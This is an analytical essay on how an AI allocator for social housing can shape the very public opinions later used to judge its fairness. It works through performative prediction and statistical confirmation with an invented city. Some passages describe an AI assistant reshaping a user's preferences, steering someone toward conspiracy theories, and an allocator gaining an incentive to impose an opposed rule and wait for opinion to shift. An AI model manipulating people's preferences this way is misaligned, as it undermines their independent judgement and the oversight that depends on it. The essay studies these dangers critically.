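# Judging an AI allocator's fairness by opinions the allocator has shaped

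## How a rule comes to be judged by opinions it helped to form

An allocator is a system, such as an office of clerks or an AI, that decides who gets how much of a scarce good like social housing, school places or hospital beds. Its fairness rule is the principle or formula it uses to divide the good. People disagree about which rules are fair, so governments and researchers often test a rule by asking the public. But people who live under a rule for a while may come to find it fair because they live under it. Their approval then reflects the rule's influence as well as its merit, and the approval figure alone does not show how much is due to each.

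Take an invented city with far more applicants for social housing than flats. Its AI system estimates each applicant's need from their records on a scale from 0 to 1, puts their waiting time on the same scale, and ranks everyone by

score = w × need + (1 − w) × waiting time.

The city has set the weight w at 0.7. Ana sleeps in a shelter and applied last month, so her need is 0.9 and her waiting time is 0.1. Boris has a cramped but safe room and has waited for years, so his need is 0.4 and his waiting time is 0.9. Ana scores 0.66 and Boris scores 0.55, so Ana gets the flat. At a weight of 0.6, Boris would have got it, with 0.60 to Ana's 0.58.

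Before choosing the weight, the city surveyed its residents. Some wanted need alone to count, others wanted the city to respect the queue, and the weight of 0.7 was a compromise that few people were enthusiastic about. Just before the first flats changed hands, 40 per cent of 1,000 residents called the rule fair. Two years later, 64 per cent call it fair, and the city reports that the public has confirmed the rule.

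The 40 per cent is the baseline, the share of people who called the rule fair before it took effect. The 64 per cent is post-deployment approval, the share who call it fair once it is running. Between the two measurements comes exposure, which means living under the rule or watching others live under it. Boris's sister has never applied for a flat, but she counts as exposed because she hears about the list every Sunday.

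The elements of this case already exist in practice. The Northern Ireland Housing Executive gives 70 points to applicants who are homeless or about to become homeless, and 20 to those who have spent more than six months in interim accommodation (*The points system*). In Amsterdam, people with a certificate of urgency took 44 per cent of new social lets in 2017, and a housing corporation's spokesman complained that the certificate was losing its value because everyone now had to wait (DutchNews, *Social housing waiting lists grow as more ‘urgent cases’ get priority*, 2018). Los Angeles ranks homeless people for housing partly by a questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) notes evidence of racial bias in how the questionnaire is administered and in its scores, and says that AI researchers have built their own methods for allocating such resources.

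### From what people find fair to what the city should do

"64 per cent of residents call the rule fair" is a description of residents' opinions, whereas "the city should keep w at 0.7" is a prescription for the city. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction about research on algorithms in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Most of that research is prescriptive and starts from a definition of how fair decisions ought to be made, but they set out to describe people's views of fairness. They surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and asked which of ten kinds of fact about a defendant a program may fairly use in bail decisions. A majority judged five of the ten unfair to use.

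A prescriptive claim does not follow from a descriptive one without a further premise. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the example of bluffing, where the fact that many people find it okay does not settle whether it is okay. One such premise would be that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in humans. The paper rejects this premise because humans regularly behave in ways that no machine should copy.

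Designers run surveys anyway, for decent reasons. The applicants' records can't determine whether Ana should go before Boris. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that allocating scarce resources often has no neutral solution, only trade-offs between different people's needs, and that how strongly to intervene for fairness is a question of values, which requires political contest. Somebody has to pick w, and asking the residents seems better than leaving the choice to an engineer. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021) calls public opinion indispensable in discussions of AI ethics. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, review 39 studies of such opinions and report that scholars and policymakers want designers to take them into account. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According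 to Whom?*, describe researchers who hope to feed measured fairness views directly into the automated allocation of public goods. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues sketch a division of labour in which data might settle the factual questions, such as whether a feature really causes reoffending, and surveys supply the moral reasoning that leads from the facts to a verdict.

So the city probably relies on a milder premise than "copy whatever people value", roughly that a city should use the rule its residents find fair when they know what it does. That premise is respectable in a democracy, but it depends on residents bringing their own judgement to the rule. They more or less did in the survey before launch, but nobody can assume they still do two years later. The city used the first survey to choose a rule and the later one to test it, and testing a rule requires opinions that are independent of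 it in a way that choosing one does not.

Writers on risky technologies make a related distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. Taebi, in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers who look only at acceptance can overlook important ethical aspects of a risk, and that good governance has to analyse both. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects that turned used water back into drinking water, and concludes that even an ideal participation strategy would not be enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

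### The loop

The city's situation has four steps:

1. Opinions inform the rule. Residents answer a survey, and the city sets w at 0.7.
2. The city deploys the rule, and flats start going to people like Ana.
3. Exposure changes opinions.
4. The city uses the new opinions to evaluate the rule.

If the city also resets w from the new survey, the fourth step becomes the first step of another round. The process can then settle on a rule that best fits the opinions its own deployment produces. This property is called performative stability, and it does not prove that the rule is good.

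Anyone can check steps 1, 2 and 4 in the city's files. Step 3 is an empirical claim and the argument depends on it. One theoretical reason to expect it comes from system justification theory, which Hannan and colleagues summarise: people tend, often without noticing, to favour distributions that match their perception of the status quo. The authors derive the prediction that people will give a service to whoever they think gets it now. In the city, two years of watching flats go to shelter residents would then make shelter residents look like the natural people to get flats. (Their experiment with 747 participants does not test this. It varied the service on offer and the wording of the question, and nobody had lived under any rule.)

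*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects a broader body of work from psychology and economics on preferences that people form through interaction rather than already hold. It counts surveys among these interactions, because question wording and framing shift the answers. This is a problem for the baseline too, since the questionnaire influenced the 40 per cent figure even though the rule did not.

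Versions of the loop predate current AI systems. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, start from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer afterwards. They add that a technology also affects the values people use to evaluate it, and they study online discussions of Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, in which people expressed new meanings of privacy. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that AI systems can change what a word like "fairness" means once they take part in markets. If something similar happens in housing, the city's two surveys used the same word for different things, and subtracting 40 from 64 is dubious.

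*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of one person to show why it is hard to decide whose opinion should count. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about health instead, and she ends up truly content with fast food. She then endorses what the assistant did, though her earlier self might find it horrifying.

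Carroll and colleagues also give a numerical version, in which an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. By Bob's original preferences, each exposure is worth −100. Once exposed, he values further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss, while a system that uses his original preferences throughout never will. The mathematics does not determine which total to use, and they point out that the same numbers can be given a different story in which the influence looks desirable.

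The loop by itself is no objection to the city's rule, because living under a rule might teach people something. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, argues that technology deeply affects morality and that this can be fine. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands. Religious authorities warned that it would change sexual morals, and it did help to change them, but most readers today do not see the change as corruption. The example is less reassuring than it looks, because today's readers grew up after the change, so their approval is also post-deployment approval.

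### Five explanations of the rise

Approval in the city may have risen from 40 to 64 per cent because residents learned how the rule works. Many of them may have believed at launch that officials could push friends up the list, and have since found out that officials can't. A rise of this kind would support the rule, because the early objection was to something the rule does not do. The COMPAS evidence also makes this explanation plausible. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people disagreed about fairness largely because they disagreed about the facts, and reasoned much alike from the facts they assumed. However, *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reports a 2019 experiment in which explaining the procedures and outcomes of a fair-division platform did not raise perceived fairness, while letting participants change the allocation did. The city's applicants cannot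 change theirs. Still, people learn much less from a platform's explanation than from two years of watching flats change hands, so learning may still explain the rise.

The results may have been good. Perhaps fewer families sleep in shelters and nobody with a moderate need has had to wait for ever. Such results would also support the rule, provided that the rule produced them and that they bear on fairness. If the city opened 3,000 new flats in the meantime, waits would have fallen at any value of w, and residents are crediting the formula with the effect of the new flats. If an applicant approves because she got a flat, her approval mostly reflects her luck.

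Approval may also have risen because people got used to the rule. Habituation is a rise in approval that comes from familiarity with a rule rather than from any new reason in its favour. (Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's broader and more favourable sense of the word, a moral education that trains desire.) Swierstra describes technological enthusiasts who count on habituation, since vaccinations, trains and in vitro fertilisation all appalled people before they became routine. If habituation explains the city's figures, residents would by now have accepted a weight of 0.3 too, had the city chosen it, so their approval does not support 0.7 in particular.

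Resignation can produce the same answers. Boris still thinks the queue should count for more, but he went to two council meetings and nothing happened, so when the interviewer rings he says the rule is fair enough. His answer counts towards the 64 per cent, but it is evidence about his chances of changing the rule and gives no reason to keep it.

Finally, more opponents than supporters may have left the sample. At launch, 400 of the 1,000 residents approved and 600 did not. If 240 of the opponents and 40 of the supporters have since moved away or stopped answering, 360 remain on each side, and approval stands at 50 per cent although no one has changed their mind. Those departures would explain ten points of the 24-point rise without any reference to fairness.

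Several of these are probably at work together, and the approval figure looks the same whatever the mixture. Spizzirri argues that the same recorded choice can express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or strategy, and that no amount of further behavioural data resolves the ambiguity. The second claim seems too strong if the question is what caused the approval. If the city re-interviewed the same people and asked for their reasons, it could learn a good deal about who had become resigned and who had moved away. But no such data could establish that approval of a certain kind ought to count.

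The kind of approval with the best claim to count is reflective endorsement, which a person keeps after considering the rule's effects, the alternatives, and how the approval arose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a related idea, in which an AI system infers what people would want if they thought harder about what they truly value. Reflective endorsement involves less guesswork because the person does the thinking. It is also compatible with habituation. Boris's sister may have warmed to the rule only because it was familiar, but if she still approves after considering how a lower weight would affect people in shelters, her approval no longer depends on that familiarity.

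### What an unfair rule would have looked like

Suppose the city's system underrates the need of anyone with patchy paperwork, so that some of the worst-off applicants sit near the bottom of the list. Approval would probably still have climbed to 64 per cent if residents mostly got used to the rule, gave up, or moved away. The figure would then be about as probable under an unfair rule as under a fair one (a likelihood ratio near 1), so it would not confirm that the rule is fair. If residents had mostly been learning how the rule works, they might have learned about the paperwork problem, and approval might have stalled. The city, like anyone who offers approval as proof, needs evidence that would have come out differently had the rule been unfair.

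Approval does sometimes differ between a fair rule and an unfair one. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people repeatedly applied for loans, some to an AI model that treated a red group and a blue group fairly and others to one that did not. In one sub-experiment, perceived fairness averaged 19.37 under the fair model, while under the unfair model it averaged 18.75 for the red group and 17.26 for the blue group. In the other, perceived fairness did not reliably depend on whether the model was fair, or on whether it was biased for or against the person's own group, so no one could have told from those ratings alone which model the applicants had dealt with.

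## A model of the loop from performative prediction

A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the thing they predict. The paper's mathematics fits the city's loop fairly well if we substitute residents' opinions for loan defaults.

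### The framework

A predictive model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. In ordinary machine learning the data come from one fixed distribution, and the developer looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

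PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that deploying it would produce. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer who retrains on the data from a deployed stable model gets the same model back.

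The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin. A feature x, either +1 or −1, tilts the coin, and the forecast tilts it further. The chance of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, and the model forecasts ½ + θx. When μ and ε are both 0.2 and x = +1, a developer who ignores the forecast's influence picks θ = 0.2 and forecasts 70 per cent, but heads come up 74 per cent of the time. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, so it forecasts 75 per cent, and heads come up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third, so it forecasts 83 per cent when the real figure is 77. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

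When data shift, developers usually retrain on the newest data and deploy again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, meaning how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ, so if that factor is below 1, all starting models converge to the same model. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining never settles in some examples.

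### A weight the residents would not have chosen

Research on performativity and fairness has mostly studied disparities between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), for instance, studies how people's reactions to the stakes of a classification alter the known conflicts between statistical fairness measures. Kanwal and Tran come closer to the city's problem. They want designers to ask how a system changes people's preferences over time and which forms of influence are acceptable, but they discuss preferences in general. None of these works treats opinions about a rule's fairness as the data that shift. The housing model that follows is therefore an extrapolation from Perdomo and colleagues' framework.

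The city can't avoid the problem by replacing opinions with a statistical fairness measure, because deploying the allocator can change that measure too. Suppose a hospital's tool for predicting readmission has equal error rates for two groups of patients when its developers train it. Nurses then visit the patients it flags, and the visits help one group more than the other. This changes the outcomes, so the error rates are no longer equal. Measures based on what would have happened without the visits avoid much of this problem, but they require estimating those outcomes.

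Now suppose the city had ignored its first survey and set the weight w at 0.3, so that waiting time counts for more than twice as much as need. Boris gets the flat easily, with a score of 0.75 to Ana's 0.34. Each resident has a favourite weight z, and before launch the favourites average 0.7. The loss is squared disagreement, (z − w)², which means that a city trying to minimise the average loss on its latest survey simply sets w to the average favourite. Finally, suppose that exposure moves every resident 60 per cent of the way from their old favourite to the rule in force. (The 60 per cent is invented. How far fairness views really move is a question for experiments.) The average favourite becomes

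0.7 + 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.46.

The rule was 0.4 away from average opinion when the city imposed it and 0.16 away at the next survey. Officials could report that public opinion has moved most of the way toward the rule.

If they knew that opinion had moved 60 per cent of the way to the rule, they could recover the original gap of 0.4 by dividing the measured gap by the remaining 40 per cent. But they would need a good estimate of the movement. If it could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, the original gap could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.53. If opinion always moved all the way to the rule, the measured gap would be zero for every rule, and the survey would contain no information about what residents had wanted.

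Calling 0.4 the true gap also assumes that the old opinion is the right standard. If residents changed their opinion because they had learned something about the queue, 0.46 reflects the better-informed opinion, and the arithmetic would be the same.

### Whether the old opinion survives

The city reads the survey and resets the weight to 0.46. What the next survey finds depends on what exposure did to people.

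Residents may have kept their old opinion and only lean towards the weight in force. Their average favourite under any weight w is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × w, so it rises when the weight rises to 0.46. Alternatively, exposure may have replaced the old opinion. Residents then now favour 0.46, and have no reason to change their opinion again once that weight is in force.

| Weight in force | If the old opinion persists | If the shift is lasting |
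| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After one survey | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After two | 0.556 | 0.46 |
| After three | 0.614 | 0.46 |
| In the long run | 0.7 | 0.46 |

When the opinion persists, retraining recovers the original 0.7, even though no survey after launch had measured that value. Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.7. The convergence theorem applies because γ and β both equal 2 for squared loss, so the sensitivity only has to be below 1, and it is 0.6.

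*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) offers another way to read the same numbers. It mixes data that responds to the deployed model with data that does not. If 60 per cent of residents adopt whatever rule is in force and 40 per cent are unaffected by it, the averages are exactly those in the persisting column, and the paper's formula gives the same rate of progress. Read this way, the correction comes entirely from the unaffected 40 per cent. Without them, every weight from 0 to 1 would be stable. The paper also allows the unresponsive part to drift for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, a jump in rents might make even the unaffected residents care more about need, and the city's target would then move. Retraining copes with slow drift but does badly when the drift is fast and unpredictable.

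If the shift in opinion lasts, the point where retraining stops depends on the first weight. Had the city launched with a weight of 0.9, opinion would have moved to 0.82 and retraining would have stopped there. In general, retraining stops at 0.28 plus 0.6 times the first weight, so the end point can be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.88. All of these end points are stable, so the official who happened to choose the first weight in effect chose the end point too.

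The original framework cannot represent this case because its distribution map has no memory. Deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) makes the new distribution depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. One of its examples mixes the previous distribution with the response to the current model in fixed proportions. The lasting shift in the city has this form in its averages, with 40 per cent for the old opinion and 60 per cent for the rule.

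Brown and colleagues also find conditions that guarantee retraining converges. For squared loss, the influence of the previous data and the influence of the model must both be below one half. In the lasting-shift model the two influences add up to 1, so they can't both be below one half, and the guarantee never applies. Retraining still halts in the city, but it can halt at more than one point.

They also analyse a more patient procedure, in which the institution leaves a model in place until the data stop moving and only then retrains. If the shift in opinion is lasting, this is the worst thing a city could do, though it might reasonably want opinion to settle before it evaluates anything. A second period under a weight of 0.3 takes average opinion from 0.46 to 0.364, a third takes it to 0.326, and eventually the surveyed average matches whatever weight the city started with. If the old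 opinion persists, waiting does no harm, because the average stays at 0.46 however long the rule runs.

At least in this simplified model, a city can tell the two cases apart by resetting the weight to 0.46 and surveying again, but not from a single evaluation. A rebound to 0.556 means that the old opinion survived. Real residents probably fall between the two cases, with some of the shift fading and some of it permanent.

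### A score that rewards agreement

Under performative optimality, the city would compare the opinions that each rule would produce and choose the rule with the least disagreement, instead of asking whether people accept the rule they already have. This works if the old opinion persists and the spread of opinion is the same under every weight, and the city would then choose a weight of 0.7.

But rules can also change how much people disagree with each other. Average squared disagreement has two parts: the variance of residents' favourites, and the square of the gap between their average and the rule. Suppose the variance is 0.04 under a weight of 0.7, because people argue endlessly about who is really in need. Under 0.3 it is only 0.01, because most of the score is years in a queue and anybody can count those. The two rules then score as follows:

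- weight 0.7: 0.04 + 0² = 0.04
- weight 0.3: 0.01 + 0.16² = 0.0356

The rule at 0.3 wins. Residents wanted 0.7 before launch, and even after living under 0.3 they want 0.46 on average, so no survey result supports it. It wins because, like the exaggerated forecast in the coin example, it makes the data easier to fit.

This would barely show in approval figures. Suppose each resident calls a rule fair if it lies within 0.2 of their favourite, and that favourites follow a bell curve with the variances just given. Before launch, with a variance of 0.04, about 16 per cent would have called 0.3 fair. After launch, about 66 per cent do. If the city had deployed 0.7, as residents wanted, about 68 per cent would have called it fair.

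Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. When performative effects are weak, this limit is small, so a stable model is close to an optimal one. For the housing list, the limit is at least 1.2, which rules nothing out because the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's performative risk into two parts. The first is the model's loss on the current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in loss once the data respond to the model, and reducing it is what they call steering. Suppose the city's current rule is 0.7 and it considers switching to 0.3. On current opinions, the switch raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.20. Opinions then shift in response to the new rule, which lowers the loss by 0.1644 to 0.0356, slightly below the original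 0.04. An allocator trained to minimise disagreement over the long run would therefore have an incentive to make a change that residents oppose and wait for their opinions to shift. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob has the same structure, with later reactions making up for an early loss.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways in which a predictor could come to influence outcomes without any developer training it to. A model might search over possible predictions and pick those with the best expected score. A model trained on historical data might generalise badly when used in a setting where it can affect the result. Selection, for example through economic competition, could also favour predictors that influence outcomes. If cities renew their contracts with the vendors whose allocators have the highest approval after two years, then allocators that are good at shifting opinion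 will spread, even if every vendor believes it is selling a fairer formula.

The score credits a rule equally for fitting people's views and for narrowing them. Less disagreement may well be a good thing, since a city with fewer quarrels about housing may be a better place to live. But that would be a separate reason for choosing 0.3, and the city would have to weigh it openly against what happens to Ana.

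### What reaching stability can show

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point cannot show that the deployed model is not the best one, though a model with a smaller loss may exist. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes only the data from the deployed model, whereas checking optimality means comparing it with every other model, each on the data that it would have produced. A city that has settled on 0.46 can confirm stability with one survey, but that survey cannot show what residents would think after two years under 0.6.

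Stable points also exist under weak conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to 1954, when Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that sway voters, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied published price forecasts. All three showed that some forecast will come true despite its own influence, as long as the outcome responds to it without jumps. The argument also applies to the housing list. On a plot of the average favourite weight against the weight in force, both from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the average favourite equals the weight in force. So if the average responds without jumps, residents will on average endorse at least one weight once they live under it, whether or not their reactions are wise.

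If opinion does jump, there may be no such weight. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that translates into a town where everyone wants 0 whenever the weight is 0.5 or more, and 1 whenever it is lower. A council that follows the latest survey will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that an institution can overcome even this obstacle if it may randomise. They study no-regret algorithms, which over many rounds do almost as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Many standard training methods are no-regret, including a common form of gradient descent. If the institution picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture is performatively stable for any distribution map, up to an error that shrinks as the rounds go on. Farina and Perdomo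 extend a version of the result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, which covers the lasting shift.

The contrarian town can use this if its council averages all past surveys instead of following the latest. The weight starts at 0.3, moves to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and then approaches 0.5. A random pick from a long run of these weights is almost exactly stable, and Farina and Perdomo note that this mixture also becomes performatively optimal in this example. Yet in every survey, every resident wants a weight about half the scale away from the one in force. Stability only requires that no other fixed weight would have done better on the same surveys, and none would have.

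So the city would be mistaken to treat the end of its revisions as a discovery about fairness, because a competent updating method can be expected to reach stability in some form whether residents are thoughtful, lazy or perverse. Stability does mean that the city's own surveys no longer give it a reason to change the rule, which matters to whoever administers the list. If residents' old opinion persists, the stable point is also the weight they favoured at the start. But the city would need other evidence that the old opinion persists, since a lasting shift in opinion ends in stability too. Farina and Perdomo mention earlier work with cases in which the stable solutions are the worst available, in that they maximise performative risk.

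Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, show how to reach stability with fewer deployments, which matters because putting a new model into use often takes more resources than collecting data. Their earlier method needed a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε here stands for the permitted error. The new one needs roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters, so each halving of the error adds about the same number of deployments. It too makes no assumption about how people respond. This makes a previously impossible procedure conceivable for a city that can change its formula perhaps once a year.

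The procedure again produces a mixture, which in housing means a lottery over rules. If the city draws between weights of 0.6 and 0.7, Boris gets the flat on one draw and Ana on the other. Some people would find that fair, but many would be furious. Farina and Perdomo show that when the loss is well behaved and performative effects are weak enough, the institution can replace the mixture with its average, which is then stable by itself. The persisting-opinion version of the city meets that condition, but the contrarian town doesn't.

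### Detecting the influence

All of this assumes that exposure changes opinion, which the city would first have to test. Opinion also changes for reasons unrelated to the rule, and ordinary methods for detecting shifts in data cannot distinguish those changes from the rule's effect.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces CheckerBoard, a method for detecting when predictions influence the data. It divides incoming cases into groups and imposes a prediction on each group, regardless of what a model would have predicted. It then swaps the predictions repeatedly at fixed intervals. If a certain kind of case becomes more common whenever it receives a certain prediction, and a statistical test finds the pattern too regular for chance, the method reports that the predictions are influencing the data. In the experiments, longer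 intervals made detection more reliable because the feedback had time to build up, while weak effects combined with short intervals often went undetected. When the predictions had no influence, the method still reported influence in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. The experiments used either synthetic data or real datasets with feedback added by the researchers, so the method's performance on a real feedback loop is unknown.

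*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) moves the test to the stage when researchers are collecting and labelling data, before anyone has trained a model. Its method randomises interventions and looks for effects on the outcomes. The paper identifies settings in which the test would need impractically many samples. A city could borrow the idea by telling some randomly chosen residents, before launch, that the list will use 0.3 and others that it will use 0.7, then comparing the two groups' favourites. This would measure the effect of an announcement, not the effect of living under the rule.

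A housing version of CheckerBoard would use 0.3 in the eastern districts and 0.7 in the western ones, and swap the two values every year or two. The test would be slow, and people would win or lose flats because of it, but the city would learn whether the shift in opinion lasts. When the east went back from 0.3 to 0.7, average opinion there would return to 0.7 if the old view had persisted, but only to about 0.60 if the shift was lasting. Either result would show that the rule moves opinion, but not why it does.

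## When agreement counts as confirmation

In the original housing example, with a weight of 0.7, approval rose from 40 to 64 per cent in two years. Even after the city has shown that its rule changes people's opinions, anyone who wonders whether the rule is fair still needs to know how much the 64 per cent approval should change their mind.

### What a majority is worth before and after launch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "confirm". In the first, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis is more likely true than false given the evidence. In the second, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. The city needs the second sense. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that their rule is fair, and a bad survey result lowers that to 82 per cent. It would be strange to say that the result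 confirmed the rule's fairness, as the first sense implies.

Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that before launch a majority calls the rule fair with probability 0.7 if it is fair and 0.2 if it is unfair. The ratio is 3.5, so someone who started at even odds moves to 3.5 to 1, a probability of 0.78. Suppose that after two years of habituation the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The ratio is now 1.125, and the same person moves from 0.5 to only 0.53. (The calculation treats fairness as something residents can be wrong about. Anyone who thinks that a fair rule simply is one that people accept will reject it at this point.)

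Now suppose the later survey finds no majority. That result has probability 0.1 if the rule is fair and 0.2 if it is unfair, so the probability of fairness falls from 0.5 to 0.33. This drop of 17 percentage points is much larger than the 3-point rise a majority would have produced, because a majority was already 85 per cent likely. People had two years to get used to the rule, so most of them were likely to call it fair even if it was unfair.

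The asymmetry holds only if exposure makes opinion more favourable. In a place like the contrarian town, where residents turn against whatever is in force, approval after two years would be more surprising than disapproval.

Residents' approval can count as evidence that the allocator is fair only if their disapproval would have lowered officials' confidence in it. If evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must lower that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as a sign of the father's guilt but would have taken a denial the same way, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into it. A city reasons the same way if it treats approval as proof of fairness but would have treated disapproval as proof that residents needed more time.

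In the invented city, the survey at launch finds no majority, and the later one does. The first result lowers the probability that the rule is fair from 0.5 to 0.27, and the second raises it to 0.30, so on these figures the rule is less likely to be fair than it seemed before either survey. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, given whether the rule is fair, the first result doesn't affect the probability of the second. That assumption is doubtful when the same residents answer both surveys.

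A city official could reasonably object to the 0.8. If residents spent the two years learning how the list works, they would have discovered an unfair rule, and the later probabilities of a majority might be 0.9 for a fair rule and 0.1 for an unfair one. A majority would then raise the probability that the rule is fair from 0.5 to 0.9, or to 0.77 with the poor launch survey included. The official and the sceptic can therefore accept the same survey results and still disagree about what they show, because they disagree about how often an unfair rule would have won a majority by now.

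### Severe tests

That question is central to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of evidence. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data that agree with a hypothesis are evidence for it only to the extent that it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. With the invented figures, an unfair rule fails to win a majority with probability 0.8 before launch and 0.2 after habituation, so the later survey would let through four in five unfair rules.

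Severity applies to a particular claim, not to a survey as a whole. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) works through Mayo's example of a plant that discharges cooling water. The water should average about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true mean were 150, more than 97 per cent of such samples would have a lower average, so the claim that the mean is above 150 has passed a severe test. But if the true mean were exactly 153, a sample mean of 152 or less would occur only 16 per cent of the time. The claim that the mean is above 153 has therefore not passed a severe test, because the test would usually have produced a higher reading even if the mean were only 153.

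The city's survey has the same structure. If only half of all residents called the rule fair, a random sample of 1,000 would almost never show 64 per cent. The claim "most residents call the rule fair" has therefore passed a very severe test, but "the rule is fair" has passed only a weak one. A press release can easily replace the first claim with the second, because it can cite the same number for both.

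van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's account leaves out how specific a prediction is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts three rainy days next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Success with the named dates is much more impressive. By that standard "a majority will come round" is a poor prediction for the city to make. It could have predicted that approval would rise mainly among residents who had believed that officials could push friends up the list, which mere familiarity gives no reason to expect.

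They also argue that a test is stringent only relative to some rival hypothesis. Seeing a single white swan is a stringent test of "90 per cent of swans are white" if the alternative is that all swans are black, but almost no test if the alternative is that fewer than 80 per cent are white. Mayo uses the same example to warn that beating one hopeless rival does not rule out the other ways a hypothesis could be wrong, and she calls it a fallacy to treat such a win as good evidence. For the city, a hopeless rival would be that officials sell places on the list. Widespread approval is strong evidence against that, since residents would be furious, but it is very little evidence against the possibility that the formula underrates people with patchy paperwork and nobody has noticed.

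An old dispute in statistics lies behind this. Many Bayesians hold that once the data are in, only their probability under each hypothesis matters, so results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant. Mayo replies that this ignores how the data were selected. Suppose the city surveys residents every three months and stops once a majority calls the allocator's rule fair. Even an unfair rule has a good chance of getting a majority eventually, so Mayo thinks the stopping plan weakens the evidence. A Bayesian can ignore the plan if they see every survey, but not if they see only the last one.

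van Dongen and colleagues look for a middle way, in which severity determines how much a test can be expected to teach before anyone runs it. They measure this by the average size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. From even odds, the invented figures give 1.10 for the survey before launch and 0.20 for the one after habituation. The later survey was therefore worth less than a fifth as much at the moment the city commissioned it, whatever it went on to find.

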